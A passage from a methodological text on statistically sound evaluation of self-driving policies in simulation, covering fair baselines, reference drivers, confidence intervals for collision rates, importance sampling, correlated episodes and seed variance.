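Removing the ethical term completely can make the baseline as weak as the efficiency-driven one that Vakili and colleagues used. If the reward subtracts 20 for hitting a pedestrian and 5 for hitting a vehicle, a better baseline subtracts 12.5 for both. If the two kinds of collision are about equally common early in training, the average penalty per collision is similar under both rewards, and they differ only in the extra weight on pedestrians.

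Hu and colleagues tested several related learners in ordinary simulated traffic, so some of the gains can be traced to specific components. A standard reinforcement-learning program (soft actor-critic) had an average collision rate of 12%. The same program with an explicit safety limit averaged 10%, and their full method averaged 4%. The safety limit alone therefore accounts for only 2 of the 8 points of improvement, and even those are uncertain because the reported spreads are 7 and 5 points. Most of the improvement came with the other additions, such as a model that predicts how surrounding vehicles will respond. Without the result for the program with only the safety limit added, readers could easily credit the limit with all of the improvement.

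### Reference drivers

A reference driver defines "as good as a careful human" in numbers. A well-known example is in UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation's model of a competent driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². This model determines which collisions an automated system has to avoid.

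At 50 km/h, the regulation's modelled driver would need about 33 metres to stop, compared with 26 metres for the simpler driver in the table. If a child appeared 24 metres ahead, the regulation's driver would hit the child at about 41 km/h and the simpler one at about 20 km/h. A policy that hit the child at 30 km/h would therefore do better than the regulation's driver but worse than the simpler one. The regulation's delays are for noticing a vehicle drifting out of its lane, so anyone who uses them for a running child has to justify doing so.

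Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict." This driver is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone, so it is a higher standard than the average driver.

Waymo compared its car with a modeled human driver after the car, with nobody inside, hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. The child, who had run into the road from between stopped vehicles, had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used its model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

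The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also has the car travelling at 17 mph but gives no impact speed. The 6 mph and 14 mph figures come only from Waymo. Waymo's statement omits the modelled driver's reaction time and the strength of the braking, and the answer about simulations and other analyses is blank in the public copy of its later reply to the road-safety agency NHTSA.

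Those missing numbers could change the comparison a great deal. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres. At 17 mph the car covers the 2-metre difference in about 0.26 seconds, so a modelled human who reacted that much sooner would have matched it. One who reacted 0.15 seconds later would not have braked at all before contact.

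The comparison also appears to start both drivers at the same speed, which leaves out how fast each would have chosen to drive. Under constant braking, the distance covered is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes $17^2-6^2=253$ units, while stopping from 15 mph takes only $15^2=225$. So if the car had been going 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, the same reaction time and braking would have stopped it before it reached her. This holds for any reaction time and any constant braking strength.

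NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a preliminary evaluation opened on January 28, examines whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency also planned to examine how the system follows posted speed limits around schools. The collision happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in the next 9 metres by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s².

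Neither agency has announced a conclusion on its pages about the case. The NTSB says all aspects of the crash are still under investigation. A November 9 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's January investigation but no outcome.

If Waymo's figures are right, the comparison supports only the claim that, once the child was visible, the car responded faster than the modelled human and hit her more gently. One case, chosen because a collision occurred and analysed by the company involved, can't show how often either driver would get into such a situation. A simulated test can show more by running the reference driver through every variation twice. In the first run, the reference driver takes over when the child appears, at whatever speed the policy had chosen, which isolates the response. In the second,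 it drives the whole approach, so the comparison also covers the choice of speed.

Human drivers can serve as a baseline instead of a model. Hu and colleagues put 10 licensed drivers in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens. One scenario was a left turn across traffic with pedestrians crossing, and the other was a highway on which a vehicle suddenly stopped or cut in. Hu and colleagues report that their policy outperformed both the human drivers and the other programs.

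This comparison with human drivers is better evidence about people than a guessed reaction time, but it was uneven. The policy received exact distances, speeds and directions for surrounding vehicles, while the humans had to judge them from screens. The policy had also practised each scenario for 1,000 episodes, while the humans had one standardised training session. But every highway episode contained an emergency, so the drivers soon had reason to expect one, which probably made them more alert than they would be on a real road. These effects work in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown, so the result is better evidence about driving in this simulator than about driving in general.

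### A planner that knows the future

A collision is unavoidable in some variations, and a planner with complete knowledge of the episode can help identify them. Researchers can build one by recording how the other road users move, then searching many sequences of braking and steering for one that avoids a collision. Finding one proves that the collision is avoidable given those movements, but a failed search is inconclusive because it may have missed a solution. The recorded movements are only an approximation if other road users would have reacted to the new path.

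Variations in which a collision is unavoidable can hide differences in skill. In the earlier range of 8 to 16 metres, the car with the 0.2-second delay hits the child in 85% of variations. Excluding distances under 12.1 metres, where even instant braking fails, lowers the rate to 70%. Both figures belong in the report, because impact speed still matters when a collision can't be prevented.

The result depends heavily on when the planner may start to act. If it has to wait until the child appears 8 metres ahead, the child is too close for the car to stop. One second earlier, the car was 22 metres away and could have stopped easily. A planner that knows the future and can act at any point in the approach would avoid nearly every collision, including those no real driver could have foreseen. The most useful starting point is therefore the moment when the hazard becomes visible. It is fairer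 to judge any earlier braking separately, against a reference driver that never sees the future.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every driver should face the same variations. The surest way is to save the actual distances, speeds and timings in a file and use it for every run. A shared random seed may not be enough, because if the traffic program draws a new random number whenever a vehicle approaches a junction, two policies that drive differently will soon face different traffic. With identical variations, researchers can also compare results case by case, which calls for statistical tests designed for paired results.

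The drivers also need the same information. In the running example, a policy with a 0.5-second delay hits the child in 58% of variations. If it could detect the child behind the parked vehicle half a second before she came into view, that head start would cancel the delay, and its collision rate would fall to about 0.5% with no change in driving skill. When a baseline reads positions from the simulator, a short filter can remove anyone the car could not yet see. Where that is impractical, as with PDM-Lite's default behaviour, the table should mark the baseline as having privileged information.

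Unequal tuning is harder to spot. Wu and Lin report the best settings for the learner both with and without the ethical term, which is fairer than tuning only the new method. However, the ethical version has two extra settings, so it has more combinations to try and more chances of a lucky result. Suppose every combination has a true collision rate of 20%, and researchers test each one on 50 independent variations. On average, the best of 5 combinations will have a measured collision rate of about 14%, and the best of 20 about 10%, although all of them are equally safe. Researchers should give each method the same number of tuning attempts, the same training time and the same number of training runs. They should also choose the settings on separate variations and report how many they tried. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained all their learners with five seeds.

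Stopping rules can also favour one side. Zimmerlin and colleagues raised their model's driving score by making it stop early. None of the five entries they list for the challenge's hidden test routes completed more than 18.1% of the distance on average, and they infer that all the strong entries stopped early, whether deliberately or not. Comparing an entry that stops early with one that drives on is a poor way to tell which drives better. In a hazard test, a baseline that brakes and never restarts will run out of time after the child has crossed. For a fair comparison, the report must either give that baseline a simple rule for driving on once the road is clear or judge every driver only until the child has crossed.

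Finally, researchers should name the baselines before they see any results. Suppose a new policy has a collision rate of 30% in each of three scenarios:

| Scenario | New policy | Rule-based planner | Efficiency-driven policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed signal | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Cyclist | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Child | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The learned policy beats the planner only in the cyclist scenario, but it beats the efficiency-driven policy in the other two. If researchers can pick a different baseline for each scenario after seeing the results, they can report three wins out of three using only accurate numbers. A dated plan that lists the baselines, their versions and their settings makes this easy to detect. Researchers can still add another baseline later if a reviewer suggests a good one, provided they label it as a late addition and keep the original rows.

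## How uncertain a collision rate from a few episodes is

Three collisions in 10 episodes are compatible with true collision rates from about 11% to 60%. With 90 collisions in 300 episodes, the measured rate is still 30%, but the range narrows to between 25% and 35%. Both ranges assume a single policy and independent episodes. Episodes that resemble one another provide less information, so their ranges should be wider.

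### The binomial model

The usual model treats each episode as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "collision" with probability $p$. One particular sequence of $k$ collisions and $n-k$ clean episodes has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Multiplying by the number of possible orders gives the probability of exactly $k$ collisions in $n$ episodes:

$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The car described earlier, which brakes after 0.2 seconds, hits the child in 24% of variations when the distance is uniformly distributed between 12 and 24 metres. In ten episodes the most likely result is two collisions, with a probability of 29%. But about 6% of such tests would record no collisions, and about 7% five or more. So the same car could have a reported collision rate of 0% in one paper and 50% in another.

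In a deterministic simulator, the only randomness comes from drawing the variation. The true collision rate is therefore the probability that a variation drawn from the chosen distribution leads to a collision. This rate changes with the distribution, as it did earlier for this car.

*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes the same dependence in benchmarks that average over several environments. An environment has more influence on the average if the set includes many slight variants of it. A test with 28 child variations and 2 cyclist variations is mostly a test of the child scenario, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

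Two common designs don't quite fit the coin model. If researchers run every cell of a 36-cell grid in a deterministic simulator, they know the rate over those 36 cells exactly. But they don't know how the policy behaves between the grid values, and a binomial interval doesn't measure that. In the other design, researchers draw a fixed number of variations from each scenario type, say ten from each of three. The measured rate then varies somewhat less than it would under the binomial model, so the usual intervals are slightly too wide.

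### No collisions at all

A test of a good policy may well end without a single collision. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Episodes, all without a collision | 95% upper limit | Rule of three, $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
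| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Ten clean episodes therefore don't rule out the car with the 24% collision rate.

The shortcut in the last column comes from taking logarithms, which gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p\approx3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who read about an operation with no reported complications. They give it for samples of more than 30, and in smaller samples the rule overstates the limit. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests $3/(n+1.7)$ instead, which gives 25.6% for ten episodes.

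The 95% describes the method used to calculate the 25.9% limit, not the probability that this policy's rate is below it. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, defines a 95% confidence interval as one that would contain the true value in roughly 95% of repeated experiments. Calculating the probability for one particular policy requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test.

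### Intervals when there are some collisions

With $x$ collisions, the measured rate is $\hat p=x/n$, and the interval in most introductory textbooks is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald interval approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve. With no collisions, the observed rate $\hat p$ is zero and so is the interval's width, which would mean that a single clean episode is enough to know the collision rate exactly. With one collision in ten episodes, the 95% interval runs from −9% to 29%, even though a collision rate can't be negative.

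These failures also make the interval contain the true rate less often than it should. If a policy's true collision rate is 5%, about 21% of 30-episode tests record no collisions and give an interval from 0% to 0%. The supposed 95% interval therefore misses the true rate in more than a fifth of tests.

A larger sample does not always improve the interval's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the exact coverage in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. For a true rate of 0.5%, the interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The extra trial moves the upper limit for a sample with exactly one failure from just above 0.5% to just below it. The intervals for these samples, about 15% of the total, therefore miss the true rate. Many textbooks allow the interval when both $np$ and $n(1-p)$ are at least 5 or 10. With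 a true rate of 50% and 40 trials, both are 20, but the coverage is only 91.9%.

The Wilson interval fixes most of this by calculating the margin of error from each candidate rate $p$ instead of from the measured rate. It keeps every $p$ for which

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $z=1.96$ for 95%. Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the limits:

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

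For 17 collisions in 40 episodes, the centre is $18.92/43.84=43.2\%$ and the margin is 14.6 points, so the interval runs from about 28% to 58%. The same interval applies to the Ethical Decision Head's 17 correct answers out of 40, so that score alone doesn't rule out a true accuracy of 50%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which $x$ or more collisions would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which $x$ or fewer collisions would have that probability. For 17 collisions in 40 episodes, it runs from about 27% to 59%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, but this guarantee makes it wider. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless someone needs that guarantee. For 40 trials or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys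 interval.

| Collisions | Method | 10 episodes | 30 episodes | 100 episodes | 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wilson | 0–27.8% | 0–11.4% | 0–3.7% | 0–1.3% |
| 0 | Clopper-Pearson | 0–30.8% | 0–11.6% | 0–3.6% | 0–1.2% |
| 1 | Wilson | 1.8–40.4% | 0.6–16.7% | 0.2–5.4% | 0.1–1.9% |
| 1 | Clopper-Pearson | 0.3–44.5% | 0.1–17.2% | 0.03–5.4% | 0.01–1.8% |
| 2 | Wilson | 5.7–51.0% | 1.8–21.3% | 0.6–7.0% | 0.2–2.4% |
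| 2 | Clopper-Pearson | 2.5–55.6% | 0.8–22.1% | 0.2–7.0% | 0.1–2.4% |
| 5 | Wilson | 23.7–76.3% | 7.3–33.6% | 2.2–11.2% | 0.7–3.8% |
| 5 | Clopper-Pearson | 18.7–81.3% | 5.6–34.7% | 1.6–11.3% | 0.5–3.8% |

Vakili and colleagues report that their policy reacted too late to the child in a "small fraction of trials." If that was one trial out of ten, the true rate of late reactions could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

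The upper limits for zero collisions are higher here than in the earlier table because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, whereas the earlier limit allows the whole 5% at the upper end. Either is acceptable, but researchers should choose before the test, because switching to the one-sided limit after seeing zero collisions lowers the upper limit without any new evidence.

The Wilson interval is a good default for describing a measured rate, but it is less reliable for very rare events. Brown and colleagues show that its coverage can fall to about 84% in large samples when the true rate is around $0.18/n$. At that rate, the test usually records no collisions, but when it does record one, the interval's lower limit is just above the true rate, which makes the policy look more dangerous than it is. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is safer for claiming that a rate is no higher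 than some value, because its coverage guarantee holds for every true rate.

### Rare, severe collisions

The collisions that matter most are often the rarest. If a policy hits someone at a fatal speed in 1% of variations, the probability that 30 episodes include no such collision is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. With 100 episodes, it is still 37%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 299 episodes.

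Estimates of total harm are even less certain. On the steeper of the two illustrative injury curves from earlier, a collision at 10 km/h carries a 1.8% risk of serious injury and one at 50 km/h carries a 50% risk. A policy that collides at 10 km/h in 10% of variations and at 50 km/h in 1% causes an expected 0.68 serious injuries per 100 episodes, of which the fast collisions account for 0.5. Hardly any 30-episode test gives an estimate close to 0.68. The 74% of tests with no fast collision give an average estimate of about 0.18, roughly a quarter of the true value, and a test with one fast collision gives about 1.85, nearly three times the true value.

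The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. It draws new samples from the recorded episodes, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies between them. Krishnamachari warns that it assumes the recorded sample is representative. If the recorded episodes include no fast collision, the new samples won't either, and the interval will be narrow and much too low. If they include no collisions at all, the interval will have zero width, like the textbook interval.

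It therefore makes sense to report the number of high-speed collisions separately, with its own upper limit. If a policy has no impacts above 30 km/h in 30 episodes, the rate of such impacts could still be as high as 9.5%, so it would be misleading to call the policy free of severe collisions.

### The same arithmetic on the road

Deaths on real roads are far rarer than any of these events. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate a low death rate. They started from the US figure for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as an independent trial with reliability $R$, the probability of surviving it without a death, they used

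$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

where $C$ is the confidence level. This is the zero-collision formula solved for $n$. For 95% confidence it gives 275 million miles without a single death, and the rule of three gives the same number: $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

Estimating the death rate takes much more driving than putting a limit on it. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to record about $(1.96/0.2)^2=96$ deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Demonstrating a 20% improvement over human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects it, would take more than 11 billion miles. In simulation too, precision depends mainly on the number of events, so estimating a 1% rate of fatal-speed collisions to within 20% takes roughly 9,500 episodes.

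When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026. It had reported more than 220 million through the end of March (Waymo, 2026). At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo nevertheless says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million. The national benchmark also covers all US roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas. Waymo's total combines miles from many software versions, so it isn't a test of one fixed policy.

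Estimating the rate of more common events takes far fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety conducted the study, which covered driving from 2021 to 2024, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). These figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes, giving a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, well below the human rate. At the death rate used by Kalra and Paddock, the same distance would result in about half a death on average, too few to estimate a fatality rate.

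### Adding prior knowledge

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a system-safety mailing list, objects to reasoning as if a car's mileage were all we knew about it. Nobody would develop such a vehicle without first taking many precautions, so the message favors asking how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

Bayesian statistics does this with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test. The convenient choice for a collision rate is a beta distribution, which has two settings, $a$ and $b$. After $x$ collisions in $n$ episodes, the updated distribution is

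$$\text{Beta}(a+x,\;b+n-x)$$

Collisions add to the first setting and clean episodes to the second. The average of the updated distribution is $(a+x)/(a+b+n)$.

With $a=b=1$, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. After ten clean episodes, the posterior average is 1/12, or 8.3%, and the probability that the true rate is below 10% is 69%. A confidence interval can't provide this kind of probability, which is usually what people want to know.

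Real prior knowledge can lower the upper limit. Suppose an earlier version of the policy had a collision rate of about 10% on the same distribution, and the researchers express this as a Beta(1, 9) prior. After ten clean episodes, the 95% upper limit is 14.6%, compared with 25.9% without a prior. The earlier formula gives the same 14.6% limit for 19 clean episodes. In general, a Beta(1, $b$) prior works like $b$ extra clean episodes, which leads to the Bayesian rule of three that Browne quotes, $3/(n+b)$.

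A developer who chose Beta(1, 290) could run ten episodes and report an upper limit of 1%, with nearly all the evidence coming from the prior. A good report would state $b$, explain where it comes from, and repeat the calculation with a less optimistic value. Evidence from an earlier version of the policy should also count for less, since retraining can introduce new failures.

An evaluator who wants a neutral prior still has to choose one, because the candidates give different intervals. The Jeffreys interval recommended by Brown and colleagues uses $a=b=0.5$. After ten episodes without a collision, the upper limit of its 95% interval is 21.7%, compared with 28.5% for $a=b=1$. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses such conflicts between supposedly uninformative priors to argue for priors based on real information.

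The same paper warns that cautious upper limits can lead to worse decisions later. For example, if policy A has no collisions in 10 episodes and policy B has 15 in 100, their one-sided upper limits are 26% and about 22%. Someone who picks the policy with the smaller upper limit would choose B. With the flat prior, the expected rates are 8% for A and 16% for B, so A is the better choice, although running more episodes would be better still.

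### Sampling the dangerous variations more often

Simulation allows a remedy that road testing doesn't. Researchers can deliberately run more of the dangerous variations and then correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling. If $f(v)$ is the probability of variation $v$ under the distribution of interest and $g(v)$ its probability under the one that the researchers actually draw from, each episode gets the weight

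$$w(v)=\frac{f(v)}{g(v)}$$

and the estimated rate is the total weight of the episodes with a collision, divided by the number of all episodes:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(v_i)\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. A variation that the researchers run 25 times as often as it would normally occur counts for 1/25 as much.

In an invented example, the child appears very close to the car in 2% of variations. The policy hits the child at a fatal speed in half of those and never when the child appears farther away, so the true rate is 1%. The researchers draw each variation from the close group with probability one half. Close variations then have a weight of $0.02/0.5=0.04$, and the others $0.98/0.5=1.96$. Thirty episodes would contain 7 or 8 fatal-speed collisions on average, and eight of them give an estimate of $8\times0.04/30$, or 1.07%. The typical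 error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 30 ordinary episodes. Ordinary sampling would need about 990 episodes to match that precision.

The method fails when the policy also has collisions in situations the researchers didn't expect. Suppose the policy also hits 1% of the children who appear further away, perhaps because low sun blinds the camera. The true rate is then about 2%. But 86% of these 30-episode tests would contain no such collision, so they would give estimates around 1% with a misleadingly small calculated error. Each such collision that did occur would have a weight of 1.96 and add 6.5 percentage points to the estimate. If 95% of the draws came from the close group, the weight would be 19.6 and each such collision would add 65 points. If the researchers never drew the distant variations, no correction could recover the missing collisions.

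Drawing at least half of the episodes from the original distribution keeps every weight at 2 or below, which prevents the largest jumps in the estimate. It also helps to publish the largest weights and check how much of the estimate comes from one or two episodes.

Researchers can't reweight collisions found by adversarial search this way, including those that Ghazal and colleagues produced with language models, because nobody knows how likely the search is to generate each variation. They can still use these collisions to decide which variations to sample more heavily.

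## Which episodes count as independent evidence

The usual intervals for a collision rate treat every episode as an independent draw, which is seldom true in a small test. Thirty episodes spread evenly over three scenarios can provide as much evidence as almost 60 independent episodes for a claim about those scenarios, but only as much as about 5.5 for a claim about hazards in general.

Results can differ between scenario types, between variations of one type, between repeats of one variation and between trained copies of the policy. Different claims need different things to vary:

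| Claim | What the researchers have to vary |
|---|---|
| This trained copy usually avoids the child in this one variation | Repeats, if the outcome can change between them |
| This trained copy has a low collision rate in these scenarios | Variations |
| This training method produces safe policies for these scenarios | Training runs and variations |
| This training method produces policies that handle hazards in general | Scenario types, training runs and variations |

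Testing one trained copy on a thousand variations gives a precise collision rate for that copy but no information about how another copy trained the same way would drive. Vakili and colleagues credit their ethical reward with making the car safer. This is a claim about a training method, so the number of trained copies matters as much as the number of episodes.

### Effective sample size

Episodes of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes, because a policy that brakes late for one child probably brakes late for the next. The correlation $\rho$ between them is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

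$$\rho=\frac{\text{variance of the scenarios' collision rates}}{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the average rate. Suppose a policy has a collision in 5% of failed-signal episodes, 10% of cyclist episodes and 75% of child episodes. The average is 30%, and $\rho$ is 0.102/0.21, or about 0.5.

Now let each scenario have $m$ episodes, with $n$ episodes in total, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single outcome. The number of collisions in one scenario has a variance of $m\sigma^2$ from the separate episodes, plus $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ways to pair one episode with another. Adding up the scenarios and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the overall rate:

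$$\text{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

For independent episodes it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With three scenarios of 10 episodes each and a correlation of 0.5 between episodes of the same scenario, the effective sample size is $30/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 5.5. Nine collisions in 30 independent episodes would give a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 48% for the collision rate. With an effective sample size of 5.5, the same 30% collision rate gives an interval of 8% to 69%.

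Running more episodes of the same scenarios barely helps. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of scenarios divided by $\rho$, which is 6 here, so even 3,000 episodes would count as slightly fewer than six independent ones. Even the wider interval is optimistic, because it treats $\rho$ as known, although three scenarios give only a rough estimate of it, and assumes that the researchers drew the scenario types at random from a list of hazards.

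If the claim covers only these three scenarios, weighted equally, the differences between them add no sampling error, because all three are in the test. Only the variance within each scenario remains, which is about half of the total. The 30 episodes therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 60 episodes drawn at random from a mixture of the three, provided each episode uses a different version of its scenario.

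The correlation can be even stronger in practice. *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) trained driving agents in two simulated CARLA towns and tested them in two others, on roads without other traffic. Each test town had six fixed routes, and each trained copy drove 60 episodes per town, with a route drawn at random for each episode. In one town, five copies of a baseline reached the goal in 98% and 74% of attempts on two of the routes, and never on the other four. This gives a correlation of roughly 0.85 between episodes on the same route. For a claim about other routes in similar towns, those 300 episodes provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones.

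### New variations or repeats

Suppose a policy collides in 3 of 10 variations in a deterministic simulator. Running each variation ten times produces 30 collisions in 100 episodes. Treating these episodes as independent narrows the interval from 11–60% to 22–40%, even though the repeats add no information. The formula for effective sample size corrects for this. Repeats of the same variation are identical, so their correlation is 1 and the 100 episodes count as $100/(1+9)=10$.

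Repeats that can differ carry some information. If researchers run $S$ variations with $R$ repeats each, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{SR}$$

Here $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the collision probability across variations, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance between repeats of the same variation. For a fixed total of $SR$ episodes, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as $S$ grows, so it is best to give each episode a new variation.

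The difference can be large, as the car with the 0.2-second delay shows. It needs 14.8 metres to stop. Suppose the child is set to appear 12 to 24 metres ahead, and simulator noise shifts this distance at random by up to 50 cm either way. The outcome is then uncertain only if the set distance is between 14.3 and 15.3 metres, which is a twelfth of the range. Within that metre the collision probability $q$ falls steadily from 1 to 0, and $q(1-q)$ averages 1/6. So $\sigma_r^2$ is $1/12\times1/6$, or 0.014, while $\sigma_v^2$ is 0.167.

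| Design | Episodes | Typical error of the collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variations, once each | 10 | 13.4 points |
| 10 variations, three times each | 30 | 13.1 points |
| 3 variations, ten times each | 30 | 23.7 points |
| 30 variations, once each | 30 | 7.8 points |

Starting from 10 episodes, 20 repeats lower the error by 0.3 points and 20 new variations lower it by 5.6.

Repeats can still be the better choice if new variations are expensive. If preparing a variation costs $c_v$ and running an episode costs $c_r$, a second run of every variation is worthwhile when

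$$\frac{c_v}{c_r}>\frac{2\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_r^2}$$

In this example the threshold is about 24. Simulated tests rarely come close to it, because a program can draw new distances and speeds with very little computation. Tests on a track might come close if a crew has to move parked cars and reset a dummy each time. The threshold is lower when the policy acts partly at random, because $\sigma_r^2$ is then larger.

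A few repeats are worth running anyway, to check whether the simulator is as deterministic as its settings suggest. The best variations to repeat are those where the car only just hit or missed someone, because small differences are most likely to change the outcome there.

### How much the simulator varies

CARLA's developers called the simulator "reproducible, but not entirely deterministic" in their 2018 release note for version 0.8.2. They compared the camera images from two runs on the same machine with the same seeds. For the first 20 seconds, the images differed only in a few places, because surface textures had loaded at different times. Then one pedestrian bumped into another, which made the car wait longer, and the two runs diverged.

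They also ran the whole benchmark three times with two learned agents. The standard deviation of the success rate was usually under 3 percentage points, though it reached 6.6 in one condition. Rarer events varied much more, so a stable success rate does not guarantee a stable collision count. In one set of conditions, the agent trained by reinforcement learning completed 7% of its drives in traffic, with a spread of only 0.5 points, but its average distance between pedestrian collisions was 5.4 km, with a spread of 2.0 km.

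CARLA (2020) later added a seeded mode in version 0.9.11 that repeats the background traffic exactly, but only if both the simulated world and the traffic program run in synchronous mode. According to CARLA's documentation page on synchrony, users also have to switch on synchronous mode before they load the world, and they should send commands in batches because an overloaded server can lose individual commands.

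Chance and colleagues found that positions stayed within their tolerance only if the computer ran at or below 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first vehicle collision. The second condition conflicts with an ethical test, where episodes should continue after first contact. The period after a crash may be the least repeatable part of an episode, so episodes with a collision are worth repeating a few times.

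Repeated evaluations of the same trained model still produce different scores. The *FAQ* of LEAD, a project that publishes trained driving models for CARLA, gives typical variations of about 1 to 2 driving-score points on Bench2Drive, 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2 and 1 on Town13. These are rough estimates and depend on the user's system. If two models each drive Longest6 v2 once and one leads by 3 points, the lead could easily disappear in the next run. Scores probably vary more on Longest6 v2 than on Bench2Drive because its longer routes give small differences more time to grow.

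### Variation between training runs

Differences between trained copies of the same policy can be larger still. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. Although both groups came from the same distribution, the test found a significant difference between them, with a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that a difference at least this large would be very unlikely between two such groups.

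The exact p-value may not be reliable, because the test covered the whole learning curve, and neighbouring points on a curve come from the same runs and are far from independent. Also, ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits should pass an ordinary 5% test by chance. But the two average curves were visibly far apart, and a reader who saw them labelled as different algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

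In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) demonstrated a false positive by comparing two equally good algorithms, "Algo1" and "Algo2", on the same robot. With five seeds each, they got a p-value of 0.031. A 5% test is expected to make this error in one of every 20 comparisons of equal algorithms, so one case proves little about the test. It matters more that five seeds or fewer were normal at the time, and that some papers averaged only their best runs, which makes a method look better than it is, just as picking the best of many settings does.

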